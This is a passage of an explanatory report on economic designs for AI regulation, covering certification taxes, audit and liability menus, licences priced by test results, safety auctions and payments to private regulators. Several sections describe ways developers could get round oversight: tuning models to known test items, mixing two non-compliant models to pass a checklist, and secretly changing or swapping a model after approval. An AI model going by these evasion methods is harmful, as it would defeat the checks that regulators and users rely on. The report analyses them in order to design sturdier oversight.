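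The process may not start if certification costs too much. Suppose each problem in the base model causes harm of 10. Expected harm is 0.5 for a safe developer and 4 for a risky one, and the average is 1.2. If certification costs 1, a safe developer would pay 1.5 with a certificate and 1.2 without one, so nobody certifies. If each problem causes harm of 20 instead, the average charge is 2.4 and a safe developer pays 2 by certifying, so all the safe developers certify and the charge for the risky ones rises to 8.

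Surprisingly, the government should generally tax certification when certifying is costly. In the second round above, the developer with harm of 6 spent 1.5 on certification to cut its tax from 8 to 6. The other two developers' taxes each rose by 1, so the government collected the same total. Unless certification changes how developers behave, the 1.5 is wasted. A fee on certification discourages developers from paying for it just to shift tax onto others.

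But certification often changes behaviour, since a certified firm pays less if it pollutes less. For methane from oil and gas wells in the Permian basin of Texas and New Mexico, Cicala and colleagues estimate that a tax based on average emissions would cut emissions by about 4 percent, while a tax on each site's own emissions would cut them by 80 percent. They expect the voluntary scheme to come close to the 80 percent cut because nearly every site would certify. A later version of the study, *Adverse selection as a policy instrument* (Cicala, Hémous and Olsen, 2026), also finds significant welfare gains for methane.

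Uncertified firms have much less reason to improve. If the developer with harm of 10 cut it to 8, the average for the last two would fall from 9 to 8, so its payment would fall by only half the harm it prevented. In a large group, its payment would barely change. On Fryer's liability track, a developer keeps the whole saving because it pays for its own harm.

The scheme is also hard to apply to AI because the government must know the total harm. Scientists can estimate total methane emissions from air measurements, but nobody can measure the total risk of an AI catastrophe that way. The scheme might suit frequent harms such as fraud, because banks and the police could perhaps estimate total losses from AI-written scams without knowing which company's model wrote each message.

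Foreign markets pose another difficulty. Cicala and colleagues study a version of the scheme for imported steel, in which clean foreign producers certify and dirtier ones sell more to countries without the tax. With unrestricted certification, the scheme does slightly worse than an ordinary border tax based on average emissions. Risky AI developers could similarly concentrate on countries that don't charge them.

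### Penalties for claiming to be safe

On either kind of menu, a risky developer may pretend to be safe. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, works out how large the penalty for doing so must be. In the contracts Chen studies, a company that uses AI agents declares which model they run on, and less reliable models come with stricter terms. The insurer then compares the agents' record with what it would expect from the declared model.

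Lying pays if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. To deter it, the penalty must be at least

gain from misreporting ÷ chance of detection.

If a company gains 3 by falsely declaring a more reliable model and has a 25 percent chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least 12 to deter it. If detection is impossible, no finite penalty is enough. When several types of company might make the same false claim, the penalty has to deter the type with the highest ratio of gain to chance of being caught, which may not be the type with the most to gain. A penalty of 5 is enough to deter a company that gains 4 and has an 80 percent chance of being caught, but deterring one that gains 1 and has a 10 percent chance takes a penalty of 10.

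The same rule sets the minimum audit penalty in Fryer's menu. If a problem cost 10 on both tracks, the risky developer would pay 5 with an audit and 6 with liability, so it would gain 1 by choosing the audit track, which is meant for safe developers. Auditors would catch it 40 percent of the time, so the audit penalty must rise by at least 1/0.4 = 2.5, from 10 to 12.5.

Chen's rule has no upper limit on the penalty because it assumes that honest companies are never penalised. In Fryer's menu, a safe developer has a 5 percent chance of a problem and would then pay the same penalty as a risky one, so F can't exceed 30. Very large penalties are a poor substitute for good detection because they also deter safe developers, which could be penalised through bad luck.

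A company's record can be misleading too. In tests Chen cites, about 36 percent of the instructions from the model Kimi K2.5 were in an invalid format, so the agent could not carry them out. An insurer that counted these failures as harmless might reward a company for using an unreliable model. Chen therefore recommends sending such failures to a human for review and charging the company a fee.

### Developers that do not know their own risk

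A developer's choice from Fryer's menu shows what it believes about its own risk, and that belief may be wrong. With a penalty of 20, risky developers that think they are safe choose the audit, just as they accepted a small flat reward in the base model. Auditors can then find problems that these developers didn't know about.

The result is much worse if no developer knows its type. Each then estimates its risk at the average of 12 percent and expects to pay 3.4 with an audit and 3.2 with liability. They all choose liability, so none of them is audited.

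A lower penalty avoids this. At F = 15, an average developer expects to pay 2.8 with an audit and still 3.2 with liability, so everyone chooses the audit if nobody knows their type. If developers know their types, the risky ones still choose liability, because the audit would cost them 7 instead of 6. In this model, any penalty between 12.5 and about 18.3 separates developers that know their types and leads everyone to choose the audit if none of them do. This is a good reason to set F near the bottom of the range.

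### Developers that cannot pay

Strict liability, like ordinary lawsuits, does little to deter a developer that can't pay. A start-up with $2 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a $20 billion catastrophe expects to pay at most $20 million on the liability track, a tenth of the expected harm.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers which AI companies could pay $20 billion, which it treats as roughly the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could almost certainly have paid. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would plausibly have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors, unless a disaster of that size had frightened them away.

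The study concludes that inability to pay is probably not the main reason AI companies take too little care. It gives more weight to the race for market share, overconfidence and the fact that rivals share the benefits of a company's safety research. According to the study, the heads of OpenAI and xAI probably wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This claim rests on intuition rather than evidence, and the $20 billion figure is the limit of insurance, which possible harm could exceed.

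Limited assets also affect which track a developer chooses. If a company can pay at most 5, a problem costs it 5 on either track, whatever the official penalty. The audit is then always cheaper by 1, so poor developers choose it however risky they are. The regulator can restore the threat by banning the product instead of imposing a fine. If a ban would cost a poor, risky developer 20 in future profits, the audit costs it 9 and liability only 4. It then chooses liability, and its victims recover at most 5 of the 10 they lose.

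The regulator could let developers choose the liability track only if they have enough assets or insurance. An insurer collects its premium before any harm occurs, so even a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe would pay something for the risk. The rule would also have to cover subsidiaries, because a wealthy company could put its most dangerous product in a subsidiary with few assets. Chen addresses a similar tactic by adding up the risks of all entities under common control.

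### When developers and regulators disagree about harm

Even a developer that can pay may not respond to liability as intended. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that is more optimistic than society about how much harm its model will do. Charging the developer for all the harm that occurred would lead it to make the right decisions only if it shared society's beliefs.

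Suppose a model is worth 5 to its users, who would pay the developer that much for it. The regulator expects the model to do harm of 8, but the developer expects only 2. If the developer has to pay for any harm the model does, it expects a profit of 3 and releases the model. By the regulator's estimate, society loses 3.

The regulator could instead charge 8 in advance, based on its own estimate, and the developer would not release the model. But an advance charge works less well when the decision is how widely to test a model. A wider test is more likely to reveal how harmful the model is but also exposes more people to harm.

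In one version of this problem, a test on n people reveals the model's harm with probability √(n/10,000), for n up to 10,000. The regulator values this information at 10,000 times the expected net cost of exposing one person. In units of that cost, the net benefit of the test is 100√n − n, which is greatest when n is 2,500.

An optimistic developer expects good results, so it values the information more. If it values the information at 16,000 and faces the same cost per person, it will test on 6,400 people. A charge of 0.6 per person would reduce that to 2,500. An even more optimistic developer, with a value of 24,000, would still test on 5,625 people at that charge, and it would take a charge of 1.4 to reduce its testing to 2,500. The regulator can't tell the two developers apart, and the more optimistic one will pretend to be less optimistic to get the lower charge.

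Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a policy with two stages:

1. If the regulator is fairly sure that the harm will be small, it allows full release immediately. Otherwise, it limits the test to the number of users it considers best.
2. It then uses the results to decide whether to allow full release or order the developer to withdraw the model.

A limit of 2,500 users works for both developers in the example because each wants a larger test and so uses its whole allowance. The regulator doesn't need to know what either developer believes. The limit also works if developers couldn't pay for all the harm they cause, because it doesn't rely on charging them afterwards.

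Developers sometimes restrict a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic, which in April 2026 initially released its Claude Mythos model only to selected organisations. In their theory, however, a developer left to itself tests on too many people and is too willing to release the model afterwards, because it ignores most of the harm to others.

The policy also has weaknesses. Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so if an overly pessimistic regulator withdrew useful models, this would count as a success in their theory. Tests can also miss rare harms. A test on 2,500 people will almost certainly not reveal a serious harm that affects one user in a million. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and when a release is irreversible, the best policy in the theory is simply to allow or forbid it at the start.

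Unlike Fryer's menu, the two-stage policy isn't designed to identify risky developers. It is compulsory, so adverse selection doesn't arise, and the tests produce information that is new to both developers and regulators. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging for harm works well if developers know much more than regulators, the two mostly agree about the dangers, and courts can enforce the payments.

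Fryer's menu protects against only some kinds of developer optimism. A developer that wrongly believes its systems have few problems will choose the audit, and auditors may correct it. But another may expect auditors to find a problem 40 percent of the time and believe that only a tenth of such problems would ever hurt anyone. With a penalty of 20, it expects to pay 9 with an audit and 2.4 with liability, so it chooses liability and sees little reason to become safer. To restrain that developer, the regulator would need the power to limit or stop a release on the liability track too, and would need some access to the developer's test results to use that power sensibly.

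## Rewards that depend on test results: licences and auctions

A regulator can base a developer's earnings on its test results. Under one design, a developer pays a fee for a licence whose value depends on how its model does in a test. Under another, developers compete, and those with safer models win an extra reward.

In both designs, a developer needs the regulator's approval to sell its model, so staying out means giving up the market. A government that wanted participation to be voluntary would have to offer a different reward, such as a tax credit or public contracts, but the calculations would be much the same.

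### Paying for a chance at a licence

Singh and colleagues describe the licence design in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. The regulator announces a requirement, an entry fee and a menu of licences. A developer that wants to enter pays the fee, chooses a licence and submits its model for testing. For each possible test result, the licence limits how much the developer may earn, for example by capping its price.

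The licences have to meet two conditions:

- Obedience: a developer that breaks the requirement can't expect to earn back more than its fee, whichever licence it chooses.
- Feasibility: every developer that meets the requirement can find at least one licence from which it expects a profit.

If both conditions hold, compliant developers enter and the others stay out.

Suppose a model complies if it handles more than half of a certain kind of request safely. The fee is 1, and the licence is worth 2 if the model passes one randomly chosen test item and nothing if it fails. If a developer's model passes at most half the time, the licence's expected value is at most 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the developer expects no profit. If the model passes 90 percent of the time, the expected value is 1.8 and the expected profit is 0.8.

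With two independent items and a licence worth 4 for passing both, the non-compliant developer expects at most 4 × 0.5² = 1, and the compliant one expects 4 × 0.9² = 3.24. The longer test makes entering more attractive only to compliant developers. The licence resembles a clean-record bonus, except that the fee keeps risky developers out.

The arithmetic also limits the damage from developers that wrongly believe they comply. They may enter, but they rarely win a large licence. A non-compliant developer wins, on average, no more than its fee in licence value, so it has at most a one in ten chance of a licence worth ten times the fee.

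### How strict the test must be

The idea comes from research on drug approval. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that can pay $10 million for a clinical trial. An ineffective drug passes 5 percent of the time and an effective one 80 percent. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects $5 million from the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects $50 million and runs the trial. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

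To deter these companies, the fee must be at least the value of approval multiplied by the chance of passing by mistake. If approval of a frontier model were worth $10 billion and a dangerous model had a 5 percent chance of passing, the fee would have to be at least $500 million. If that chance were 0.1 percent, the minimum would fall to $10 million. The regulator could also cap the developer's earnings, but few regulators have that power. Singh and colleagues mention a version with penalties instead, in which a developer starts with a credit and loses an amount that depends on its results.

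A very strict test can keep out compliant developers too. In one of their simulations, the fee is 15 percent of the value of the market. Non-compliant developers enter if more than 15 percent of them would pass by mistake, but compliant developers also stay out if the test is so strict that they pass less than 15 percent of the time. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, study the same trade-off and check their model against public data on drug approvals. They find a critical threshold above and below which the regulator's errors change in a predictable direction, which makes it easier to choose the best standard.

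### Two bad models that pass together

The main theorem in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* shows that a regulator can achieve perfect sorting this way only if every mixture of non-compliant result patterns is also non-compliant. If that holds, and results exactly on the borderline count as non-compliant, suitable licences always exist.

A licence's expected value is an average, so if it is at most 1 for model A and at most 1 for model B, it is also at most 1 for a service that sends half of its requests to each. A licence that is profitable for the mixed service must therefore be profitable for A alone or B alone.

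Suppose the rules require a model to refuse more than 70 percent of dangerous biology requests and more than 70 percent of hacking requests. Model A refuses 100 percent of the biology requests and 60 percent of the hacking requests, while model B refuses 60 percent of the biology requests and 100 percent of the hacking requests. Both break the rules. But if a developer sends each request to one of the two models at random, its service refuses 80 percent of both kinds and complies, even though the developer has improved neither model.

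If the test is a single request, equally likely to be about biology or hacking, this service produces the same results as an honest model that refuses 80 percent of requests on each topic, so the regulator can't admit one and exclude the other. It also can't design a licence that attracts the honest model without attracting A or B.

Checklists often cause this problem because failing any one requirement means failing the whole checklist. Mixing a model that fails one requirement with a model that fails another can produce a service that meets both. A rule about the worst-served group of users has the same weakness. A rule that sets a minimum for a single average avoids it, because mixing two models whose averages are below the minimum can't produce a service whose average is above it.

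Singh and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem, each with a drawback. The regulator can treat every mixture of non-compliant patterns as non-compliant. In the example, it would then have to require an average refusal rate above 85 percent, because a model that refuses 70 percent of one kind of request and 100 percent of the other breaks the rules. That would exclude the honest model at 80 percent. Alternatively, the regulator can replace the checklist with a more lenient average. Requiring an average above 75 percent would admit the honest model, but also model A, which lets through 40 percent of hacking requests.

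If the test is long and its items are independent, the regulator can instead calculate a separate licence for each requirement and honour only the less valuable one. Neither model A nor model B can then be profitable, because each has one licence with an expected value no higher than the fee. A developer whose model refuses 80 percent of both kinds of request eventually does well on both licences. The developer that alternates between A and B would also get in, but its users would get an 80 percent refusal rate on both. Sorting still wouldn't be perfect, since developers that only just comply would need an extremely long test to make a profit.

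### What the experiments found

Singh and colleagues tested their design in three experiments. The first was a simulation with three possible test results and three banned patterns. In each banned pattern, two of the results came up 35 percent of the time each and the third came up 30 percent of the time. A developer mixed the three patterns equally, so each result came up a third of the time. The developer got a licence from a regulator that compared it with each banned pattern separately, but not from one that also banned mixtures of the patterns.

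The second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of pictures for testing whether a model can tell land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, 95 percent of the water birds appeared against water, so a model could do well by using only the background. One developer trained its model in the ordinary way, and the other used a method that concentrates on the groups of pictures a model gets wrong most often. The fee was 15, and a licence could be worth at most 250.

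After the regulator used 300 pictures for calibration, the second developer's licence grew to the full 250, while the first developer never recovered its fee. The difference came mainly from hard pictures, such as a water bird on land. This is encouraging, but the regulator had an easy task. It defined non-compliance as any mixture of the ordinary model and random guessing, so it was looking for exactly the fault the first developer's model had. A real regulator would seldom have a copy of the model it wants to exclude.

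The third experiment simulated a fairness rule, under which a model's rates of positive predictions for two groups had to differ by less than 60 percentage points. The regulator compared pairs of predictions, one from each group, and let developers bet on the result, so it didn't need a list of unfair patterns. Non-compliant developers had no reason to enter, and developers with a gap of 45 points or less entered. Some compliant developers with a gap of 50 points stayed out because the paired comparison overstates the gap. A gap of 50 points shows up as 58, which leaves little margin below the limit.

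### Evidence that arrives over time

In the two-item example, the developer loses everything after a single failure. The fairness experiment used a gentler licence, which starts at the value of the fee and rises or falls with each result at a rate the developer chooses. If the licence gains 50 percent with each pass and loses 50 percent with each failure, a developer that passes half the time expects no change. One that passes 90 percent of the time expects a gain of 40 percent per item.

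A developer might try to profit by stopping the test after a lucky run. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, work out which contracts prevent this. A non-compliant developer can't profit on average from the gentle licence, no matter when it stops, because it never expects the next test item to raise the licence's value.

Chugg and colleagues also allow the regulator to pay in instalments, each due when the running value first reaches a set multiple of its starting value. A non-compliant developer has at most a one in two chance of ever doubling that value and a one in ten chance of ever multiplying it by ten. With a fee of 1, the regulator could therefore pay 1 when the value first doubles and 5 when it first reaches ten times its starting value, because a non-compliant developer's expected payments would total at most 1/2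 + 5/10 = 1, which equals the fee.

This would suit AI developers that release a model in stages. A regulator could allow a small release at the first milestone and a wider one at the second. But it can't take back an instalment if later results are poor, so the instalments have to be smaller than a single final payment could be. The calculation also assumes that continuing the test costs the developer nothing beyond the entry fee.

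### An auction for safer models

Under a licence, a developer's reward depends on its own results, whereas *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewarding developers according to how they compare with each other. It uses an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether it wins or loses. Each developer's bid is the money it spends on making its model safer.

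1. The regulator sets a safety threshold and offers a premium for safer models, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
2. Each developer decides whether to enter and how much to spend on safety. Spending more always makes its model safer.
3. The regulator tests the models and bars those below the threshold. Their developers don't get back what they spent.
4. Developers may sell every model that reaches the threshold. The regulator pairs these models at random, and the developer of the safer one in each pair also receives the premium.

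With a threshold and no premium, a developer would spend just enough to reach the threshold, or stay out if selling the model was worth less than the cost of reaching it. The premium gives developers a reason to spend more.

Suppose reaching the threshold costs $50 million. For each developer that enters, the premium is equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to $40 million, and each developer knows only its own value. In equilibrium, where no developer can gain by changing its own spending, a developer that values the premium at $v million spends $v²/80 million beyond the threshold cost.

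| Value of premium ($ million) | Extra spending | Chance of winning | Expected gain after extra spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 20 | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| 40 | 20 | 100% | 20 |

A developer that values the premium at 20 would gain nothing by spending 20 to be sure of winning. If it spent only 1.25, it would win a quarter of the time and gain 3.75 on average, less than the 5 it gets in equilibrium.

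The premium also changes which developers enter. If selling its model is worth $47 million to this developer, it would lose $3 million under the plain threshold and stay out. In the auction, it would expect to gain $2 million (47 − 50 + 5), so it would enter.

For other distributions of values, Bornstein and colleagues show that the extra spending of a developer that values the premium at v is v × F(v) minus the area under F from zero to v, where F(v) is the share of rivals that value the premium at less than v. Every developer that values the premium at all therefore goes beyond the threshold.

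### How much the auction gains

Bornstein and colleagues calculated the auction's effects under two assumptions about the total value of approval and the premium to developers. In one, all values were equally likely, and in the other, most were near the middle. Compared with a plain threshold, the auction raised participation by up to about 15 percent and spending on safety by up to about 20 percent. It helped most when the threshold was moderately expensive to reach, because everyone enters anyway if reaching it costs almost nothing, and hardly anyone enters if it costs nearly as much as the most valuable model is worth.

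The 20 percent is an increase in spending, though an earlier version of the paper describes it as an increase in safety. How much safer the models become depends on what the money buys. To support the assumption that safety costs money, Bornstein and colleagues trained models to recognise gender from photographs of faces. As they raised the share of pictures from a minority group from 5 to 50 percent, a measure of unfairness between racial groups fell from 22.55 to 9.38. The experiment covers only one kind of model and one kind of harm. A developer might make a frontier model much safer with a cheap fix, or spend heavily on something that doesn't work.

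The comparison also favours the auction, because only the auction pays a premium. For the same total cost, a regulator could instead pay half the premium to every developer that reaches the threshold. The developer in the example would then gain 47 − 50 + 10 = 7 instead of 2. This flat payment would attract at least as many developers, but it would give them no reason to exceed the threshold. The auction's advantage is therefore in how much developers spend on safety, and the government has to pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) similarly finds that subsidies raise investment in safety but require public money.

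The reported gains are also approximate. The equilibrium formulas for the two cases include as rivals all developers for which approval and the premium together are worth more than the threshold cost. Some of these developers would stay out, because they might not win the premium and so would expect a loss.

Competition could be weak among a handful of frontier developers. If all of them stopped just above the threshold, small differences would still decide who got the premium, and the government would be paying for almost no improvement over the threshold. In repeated auctions, a developer partway through training might also submit its model early for a chance at the premium, then submit an improved version later. Bornstein and colleagues suggest limiting how often developers can enter.

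### What the regulator must know

The two designs require different information.

| | Licence | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator sets | Fee, licences and requirement | Threshold and premium |
| What it must measure | Whether results are better than a non-compliant developer could expect | Whether a model reaches the threshold, and which of two models is safer |
| What it must know about money | The most that a developer can earn from approval | Nothing about any developer's valuation |
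| What a developer must know | How often its model will pass | What approval is worth to it, and how rivals' valuations vary |

Neither regulator needs to know how many developers are risky. The auction requires less financial information, because each developer decides for itself whether approval is worth the cost, but it also requires a single safety score for each model. A regulator that cares about biology, hacking and fairness has to decide how far a better result on one makes up for a worse result on another before it can say which model is safer. It could use broad grades instead, such as a high, medium or low pass, though many models would then tie.

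The licence and the auction also select developers on different grounds. The licence selects them by how their models behave. In the auction, safety costs every developer the same and they differ only in how much they value approval and the premium, so the developer that wants the premium most wins. This may not matter if the threshold is high enough and the test is accurate, because any developer that enters must first make its model safe.

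The licence deters the developers with the most to reveal, as a high audit penalty does in Fryer's menu. This matters less if developers who stay out can't sell their models, but in a voluntary scheme they could.

### Developers that tune models to the test

Both designs assume that a model behaves in the test as it does in use. That assumption often fails when developers know what is in the test. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) cites GPT-4 and BIG-bench, a public collection of tests. BIG-bench's creators had included a unique string to mark the material as unsuitable for training. GPT-4 had memorised the string, so OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its published results. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of a more general problem, Goodhart's law, in which companies that have to meet a target improve their score instead of what it was meant to measure.

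Suppose a model is safe on only half of real requests, but its developer tunes it to pass 90 percent of test items. With a fee of 1, the developer now expects a profit of 0.8 from the one-item licence and 2.24 from the two-item one. A longer test better separates honest developers from dishonest ones, but it also makes tuning more profitable. The theorem about mixtures doesn't help here, because the tuned model's results look like those of a compliant model. The regulator needs test items that developers haven't seen, and must replace them as they leak.

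Tuning may do even more harm in an auction than under the licence design, because it takes the premium away from honest developers. Under a licence, one developer's tuning doesn't reduce what another can earn. In an auction, if rivals raise their scores cheaply, the developer that values the premium at 20 might never win it. It would then lose at least 3 by entering, so it would stay out, leaving only the developers that tuned their models. Bornstein and colleagues leave the problem for later work, but suggest that developers give the regulator access to the model and face audits and legal action if they cheat.

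A developer can also pass the test honestly and then change the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined the contracts and documentation of six AI providers. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same or that the provider will announce changes. Four providers offer fixed versions, but even these can behave differently over time. OpenAI states in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can alter the output of the same model.

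Testing after release makes such changes riskier for the developer. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) design payments for customers who suspect that a provider is secretly sending their requests to a cheaper, worse model. The payments depend on ongoing tests and remain fair even if the customer can leave at any time. A regulator could similarly make a licence depend on ongoing tests of the public service, run through ordinary customer accounts. To pass, the developer would have to keep using the approved model or be able to tell the regulator's requests from everyone else's.

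### Developers that avoid risk or doubt themselves

The licence example assumes that developers care only about their average gain. Bates and colleagues show that non-compliant developers still stay out if they dislike risk, but some compliant ones may stay out too. Suppose a developer minds losing a dollar twice as much as it likes gaining one. With a fee of 1 and a licence worth 2, it gains 1 if it passes and loses 1 if it fails, so it enters only if it passes more than two-thirds of the time. A developer whose model passes 60 percent of the time is compliant but stays out.

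The gentler licence reduces this problem. A developer that passes each item 90 percent of the time has only a 35 percent chance of passing ten in a row, so it would usually lose its fee under a ten-item all-or-nothing licence. If the licence's value instead rises or falls by 50 percent with each item, the developer makes a profit unless it fails more than three items, which gives it about a 99 percent chance of a profit. The licence is worth only about 29 on average, instead of 357, but a cautious developer may well prefer it.

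The auction puts risk on exactly the developers that the premium was meant to attract. The developer with a model worth 47 spends 55 in total. It has an even chance of winning the premium, and it gains 12 if it wins and loses 8 if it doesn't. If it weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, it stays out. Bornstein and colleagues describe an alternative that would solve this, in which each developer's share of the premium depends on its rank. This developer ranks in the middle, so it would get half the premium and gain 2 for certain.

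Many developers also don't know whether their models comply. For example, the fee might be 1 and the licence worth 2, with noncompliant models passing the test 50 percent of the time and compliant ones 90 percent. A developer should then always enter, even if it is almost sure its model doesn't comply, because on average it breaks even if the model is noncompliant and profits if it is compliant.

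If the licence were cut to 1.5, the developer would expect 0.75 in the bad case and 1.35 in the good one, so it would enter only if it thought the good case had more than about a 42 percent chance. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) uses this reasoning to work out what a regulator can infer from a company's decision to apply. A company with more to lose must be more confident before it applies. But the smaller licence also excludes compliant developers whose models pass less than two-thirds of the time. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proposes a menu of tests instead, so that a developer's choice reveals how confident it is.

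### Developers that cannot afford the fee

A small developer with a safe model may not be able to afford the entry fee. Lowering its fee from 1 to 0.5 while keeping the licence worth 2 would also attract non-compliant small developers, because their expected reward of 1 would exceed the fee. The regulator has to reduce both the fee and the licence's value, for example to 0.1 and 0.2. A developer that did well could then use its earnings to pay for a larger licence.

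This works only if the other costs of entering are also small. If preparing a model for testing costs 0.2 regardless of the licence's size, even a developer that always passes would lose money on the small licence. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that making developers prove compliance could raise the cost of entering the market and strengthen the largest companies.

A safe developer could try to borrow the fee, since it expects 1.8 for every 1 it pays. But a lender can't see how safe the model is either. If developers repay the loan only when they pass the test, non-compliant developers will also want to borrow, because they share in the gains and leave the losses to the lender. The lender would then face the same adverse selection that the fee was supposed to prevent.

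The auction is harder to scale down. Every developer has to reach the same threshold and spend the $50 million before it sells anything. The regulator could pay part of the premium in advance to help poorer developers enter, but it would then also be paying developers whose models fail.

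## Paying private regulators: bounties against revocable payments

Licences and auctions both need someone who can test advanced AI accurately. Governments may struggle to hire enough people with the necessary skills, so they could license private companies to do the testing. The most obvious way to pay these companies is for each unsafe developer they catch, but this can leave them with little reason to test carefully.

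### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, set out a system of this kind, which they first proposed in 2019:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars or a limit on how often a bank's AI approves fraudulent transactions.
2. Private regulators develop ways to achieve that outcome. The government licenses those that can show results, and continues to audit them.
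3. Every company covered by the rules must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one.

The system is meant to solve two problems. Legislatures and agencies are slow to turn laws into technical requirements for AI. Industry bodies have more expertise, but if they write the standards, private companies end up settling questions that Hadfield and Clark think democratic governments should decide, such as what counts as discrimination. In a regulatory market, the government sets the goal and private regulators compete to find the best way to reach it. A bank regulator, for example, might build software that continually samples banks' transactions.

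Developers can't opt out, but as with voluntary certification, they still choose and pay their overseers, so a lenient regulator may win more business. Careful oversight of frontier models is also expensive. The government could subsidise it, but if it can't tell careful regulators from careless ones and pays them all the same flat amount, the careless ones still make more money.

### Two ways to pay

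*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways for a government to pay regulators based on their results. With a bounty, the government pays a regulator for each unsafe developer it catches. With a "vigilant" payment, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back if the regulator fails to catch an unsafe developer.

In their model, being careful costs a regulator 1. A careful regulator catches 60 percent of unsafe developers, and a careless one catches none. Developers can see how careful their regulator is before they decide how to behave, and they follow one of three strategies:

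- always safe
- always unsafe
- safe only under a careful regulator (conditionally safe)

The table shows a regulator's profit if the payment is 2.

| Developers' strategy | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant payment, careful regulator | Vigilant payment, careless regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Always unsafe | 0.2 | 0 | −0.28 | 0 |
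| Conditionally safe | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bounty favours careful regulators only while developers are always unsafe, when a careful regulator's expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2. If developers start to behave safely under careful regulators, those regulators catch nobody and lose 1, so the bounty no longer rewards care.

The vigilant payment favours careful regulators when developers are conditionally safe. If developers are always safe, a careless regulator also keeps the payment and saves the cost of being careful. If developers are always unsafe, even a careful regulator usually loses the payment. The formula implies that the regulator oversees two competing developers and must catch both to keep the payment. This happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of the time, so a careful regulator's expected payoff is 0.36 × 2 − 1 = −0.28.

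When developers are always unsafe, a bounty has to exceed 1.67 to encourage care, and a vigilant payment has to exceed 2.78. When developers are conditionally safe, a vigilant payment has to exceed 1. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), the journal version of the study, reports that a vigilant payment of 2 encourages care even when developers are always unsafe, which contradicts the payoff table. The claim would be true if the government judged the regulator on each developer separately, because the threshold would then fall to 1.67.

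Bounties work even worse if careless regulators sometimes catch an unsafe developer. Conditionally safe developers are unsafe only under careless regulators, so only careless regulators can collect bounties for catching them. If careless regulators catch 20 percent of unsafe developers and the bounty is 2, they earn 0.4 on average, while careful regulators lose 1.

### How behaviour spreads

The comparison builds on a model of an AI race that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, also use. Two developers compete for a prize of 10,000. A safe developer needs 100 rounds of work to win it, so the prize is worth 100 per round. An unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast but, in this example, has a 60 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Ignoring small costs and revenues along the way,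 the average results per round are:

- If both are safe, they share the prize and get 50 each.
- If one is unsafe, it wins the race and gets 0.4 × 150 = 60, while the safe one gets nothing.
- If both are unsafe, they get 0.4 × 75 = 30 each.

Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer 50 to 30.

If an unsafe developer is s times as fast as a safe one, safety is better for developers as a group when the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, but it spreads without intervention only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5, safety is better for the group but does not spread on its own when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues argue that regulation is needed only in this range.

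Strategies spread by imitation. A developer compares its profit with that of another developer chosen at random, and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other earns and β is how strongly developers respond to differences in profit. If both earn the same, the probability is 50 percent. Regulators imitate each other in the same way. Developers and regulators also occasionally try a new strategy at random.

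In Bova and colleagues' model, a careful regulator slows the unsafe developers it catches to half the speed of a safe one. With the numbers above, and rivals equally likely to be safe or unsafe, this raises a safe developer's average result from 25 to 45 and lowers an unsafe developer's from 45 to about 35, so safe development spreads.

Bova and colleagues set the payment at 1.2 and calculated what 50 developers and 50 regulators would do in the long run. Under the bounty, regulators were careless and developers in the problem range remained unsafe. This wasn't a fair test of the bounty, because a bounty of 1.2 doesn't cover the cost of care even when every developer is unsafe (0.6 × 1.2 − 1 = −0.28).

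Under the vigilant payment, many regulators were careful and fewer developers were unsafe, but the improvement didn't last. Once developers were safe under any regulator, careless regulators kept their payments and earned more than careful ones. Other regulators copied the careless ones, and unsafe development became profitable again.

### How much to pay, and what can go wrong

The vigilant payment has to exceed the extra cost of care, which is 1 here. But a very large payment keeps regulators careful even when the risk is low, so they slow down developers whose speed benefits society. Bova finds that a detection rate of about 60 percent best matches developers' behaviour to what society wants, since a higher rate deters too much risk-taking and a lower one too little.

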